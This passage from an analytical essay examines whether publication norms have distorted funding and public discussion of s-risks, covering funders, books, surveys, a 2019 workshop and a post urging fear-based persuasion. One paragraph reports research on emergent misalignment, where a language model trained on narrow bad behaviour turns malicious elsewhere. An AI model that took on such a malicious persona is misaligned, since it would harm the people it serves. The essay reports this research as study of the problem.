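Funders have good reasons not to divide money this way. They may think s-risks are much harder to prevent, or that alignment research already reduces them. They may also doubt that a small research group could use a hundred times as much money well. The low share could therefore be a result of distortion, but a well-informed funder could also choose it because they saw few worthwhile projects to fund.

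The centre's accounts suggest that a lack of money did not always limit its work. It planned a smaller budget for 2023 because of a funding shortfall, but over 2022 and 2023 together it received £6.4 million and spent £3.7 million. If the norms hindered the work in those years, they may have done so by making it harder to find people, since the centre's caution about communication limited its outreach.

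In 2025, however, the Center on Long-Term Risk received a record number of applications for its summer fellowship. It hired four fellows, keeping the group small so that it could supervise them well. Clifton stepped down as executive director that January, and the research director, Mia Taylor, left in August. For 2026, the center was trying to raise $400,000 to hire a few more researchers and a community coordinator.

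### Work on s-risks under other names

Some relevant work doesn't appear in these figures because the people doing it describe it differently. Macroscopic, a Swiss funder that supports the Center on Long-Term Risk, gave $30 million to AI safety in 2025 and may give up to $100 million in 2026, according to Manifund. Its founders include Jonas Vollmer, who co-wrote the 2019 guidelines, and David Althaus, who co-wrote the 2016 case for reducing s-risks.

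Macroscopic's priorities in AI safety are preventing misuse, the welfare of AI systems, and cooperation between advanced systems. These fairly closely match the three usual routes to an s-risk: malice, accidents that create suffering digital minds, and conflict. Much of the money may go to projects whose staff never think about astronomical suffering, so some of it, but not all, should count as spending on s-risks.

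The Center on Long-Term Risk's own research shows how this can happen. Its staff helped to discover *emergent misalignment*, in which a language model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour becomes malicious in unrelated situations. The centre studies malicious AI personas because it considers them especially worrying as a source of s-risks. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have followed up the work, and people who don't believe in s-risks also have reason to want language models that aren't malicious.

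The centre is also drafting proposals to AI companies about how their systems should bargain, so that conflict between the systems would do less harm. The people who build these systems may therefore hear more of the arguments than the public does. If so, the norms distort public opinion more than they distort the decisions that most affect s-risks.

### Books, career advice and surveys

Several of the best-known texts on AI risk discuss outcomes worse than extinction briefly or together with other disasters.

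Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which includes a permanent dystopia as well as extinction. Ord puts the risk of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI at one in ten over the next century, but gives no separate figure for outcomes worse than extinction. The foundation had commented on the book before publication, so he had at least seen its views.

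William MacAskill gives the subject more space in *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which has a chapter on whether the future will be good or bad. He thinks the worst possible futures may be more bad than the best are good, but much less likely, because people often pursue good things for their own sake and rarely pursue bad things that way. He concludes that the future will probably be good on balance. MacAskill had endorsed Beckstead's guidelines, which asked writers to acknowledge that the future could go badly, and he does so in this chapter. He might have written it anyway, since it is hard to argue that the long-term future matters without asking whether it will be good.

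*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is about extinction. In *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, part of the book's online resources, they call it "overwhelmingly more likely" that AI kills everyone. They are willing to discuss unusual scenarios but don't want these to distract from the main danger. They compare building superhuman AI to drinking poison. A doctor might save the drinker with a miracle cure that leaves them paralysed, but that remote possibility is no reason to drink the poison or to spend much time discussing the cure.

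This is a kind of filter, since the authors choose what to emphasise. But they announce the choice and give a reason readers can examine, which is that other outcomes are unlikely. They don't appeal to distress, threats or violence.

80,000 Hours has changed its label for s-risks. EA Forum's *S-risk* quotes an older rating, "potential highest priority area", for problems that might turn out to be among the most important if examined thoroughly. The current label, "emerging priorities", also covers the moral status of digital minds and the gradual loss of human control over society. Both labels describe problems that are promising but not yet at the top of the list, so the change doesn't clearly mean a lower ranking. 80,000 Hours endorsed Beckstead's guidelines in 2019 and has had a page on s-risks since at least 2022, as one would expect if the guidelines had some effect.

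The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an official scientific review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, none of which is specifically about s-risks. The report draws on over a hundred experts, most of whom have probably never heard of the 2019 guidelines, and it mainly covers risks for which there is already some evidence. This suggests that a text can leave out s-risks even if no norm discourages discussing them.

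It is hard to tell from expert surveys what researchers think about outcomes worse than extinction. In the largest survey, which Katja Grace and colleagues ran in 2023, 2,778 AI researchers divided their probability between five long-run outcomes of human-level AI, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad". The survey gave human extinction as the example of an extremely bad outcome, and had no separate category for anything worse. The median researcher gave the "extremely bad" category 5%.

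Someone who expected a future worse than extinction had to put it in the same category as extinction. If one researcher gave extinction 5%, and another gave extinction 4% and something far worse 1%, both would answer 5%. But with the weighting in the example above, the first researcher's forecast has a weight of 0.05 and the second's has a weight of 0.24 (0.04 + 20 × 0.01).

The norms probably didn't cause this gap, since a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom in 2012 and 2013 already used "existential catastrophe" to explain its worst category. Still, people who see only the results may think extinction is the worst outcome that experts consider possible. Adding one answer option would fix this.

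### The May 2019 workshop

The norms restrict what people publish, but researchers can still talk privately. If the norms were keeping strong arguments out of print, people who heard those arguments in private should have come to take s-risks more seriously.

In May 2019 the foundation held a two-and-a-half-day workshop, "Preventing disvalue from AI", in the San Francisco Bay Area. The 21 participants worked on AI safety and strategy, and some came from DeepMind, OpenAI, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute. The foundation circulated nine unpublished articles and working papers among participants in its workshops that year.

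Afterwards, the participants rated the content 4.3 out of 5 on average and estimated that attending had been about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have done. This suggests that experienced researchers found some value in the private case for working on s-risks. If s-risks were neglected only because the arguments for working on them are bad, one might expect these researchers to have found the case worthless.

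The workshop feedback is weak evidence. Researchers who thought the subject was silly would probably have declined the invitation. The foundation was reporting on its own event, and people tend to be polite to their hosts. Attendees could also have valued the workshop for the people they met, or because cooperation between AI systems interested them whether or not it prevents an s-risk.

The biggest problem is that the ratings measured satisfaction, not whether anyone raised their estimate of the probability of an s-risk or did so because of something unpublished. The foundation reported that several attendees of its workshops had become more involved in relevant research, but it didn't say how many it had expected to do so anyway.

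Large funders can also ask to see private research. If Open Philanthropy's staff saw the strongest private arguments before the 2019 grant, those arguments persuaded them to give a modest sum but not to treat s-risks as a leading priority. What they saw isn't publicly known.

Someone could follow up with little effort by asking the 21 participants what probability they gave an s-risk before the workshop, what they give it now, and whether anything they heard in private changed their estimate. They could answer without disclosing any of the material, but after seven years they might misremember their earlier estimates.

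### Distortion in the other direction

People can also give these outcomes too much weight. Adding details to a scenario cannot make it more probable, but it makes the scenario easier to picture and often makes it seem more likely. A reader who wrongly raises the probability of a worse outcome from 0.1% to 1% after reading a frightening story is off by a factor of ten, as is a reader misled by a lack of discussion, but the two rank the outcomes in opposite orders.

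A LessWrong post, *ai doomers should raise hell*, recommends talking about suffering as a way to persuade people. The author argues that warnings of extinction have failed to slow AI companies down because leaders are used to hearing that nuclear war or climate change might kill everyone. Suffering is more concrete, the author says, and fear of hell once persuaded medieval nobles to pay for cathedrals. The author accepts that s-risks are less likely than extinction but thinks warnings about them might do more to influence powerful people.

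Commenters doubted that this would work. One did not think mildness was the reason people were unmoved by the prospect of everybody's children and grandchildren dying. The commenter added that s-risks are more speculative than extinction, and that comparing them to hell would make AI risk look like religious prophecy in scientific language. The author replied that a link with religion might help with the Trump administration. Many people treat climate change as an extinction threat and have campaigned on that basis, which also counts against the author's argument.

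Even if the strategy worked, it would distort opinion. People who choose an argument because it is frightening, while believing a different danger is more likely, also give their audience filtered evidence. But one of the author's proposals, to ask leaders for their "P(suffering)" as well as their "P(doom)", would reduce distortion. The answers would show whether people who rarely mention s-risks consider them negligible or have never thought about them.

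Popular accounts can mislead without any such strategy. *S-Risks: Fates Worse Than Extinction* (2024), a video script for a general audience by Allen Liu and colleagues at the YouTube channel Rational Animations, reports in its introduction that researchers on the topic think s-risks have "a significant chance of occurring". Its outside reviewers, some of whom had written works it cites, would have been well placed to catch mistakes about s-risks, but people who work on a danger tend to think it more likely than others do. 80,000 Hours, by contrast, describes the probability of outcomes worse than extinction as very low.

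Some of this difference comes from definitions, but a viewer who doesn't know that could easily assume the "significant chance" also applies to the worst cases.

The two sets of guidelines probably pushed opinion in different directions. In its own guidelines, the foundation asked for restraint, but it expected Beckstead's guidelines to give s-risks a better place in effective altruism's most popular material, and cited 80,000 Hours' job board as an example. A newcomer after 2019 may therefore have seen the term "s-risk" more often than they would have without the guidelines, and less often seen the argument that the whole future will be bad.

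Evidence can be filtered by adding mentions as well as by omitting them. If a writer brings up s-risks partly because colleagues agreed to do so, a reader may infer that the writer independently considers them important. A writer can reduce this problem by giving a rough probability and saying whether it covers all s-risks or only outcomes worse than extinction.
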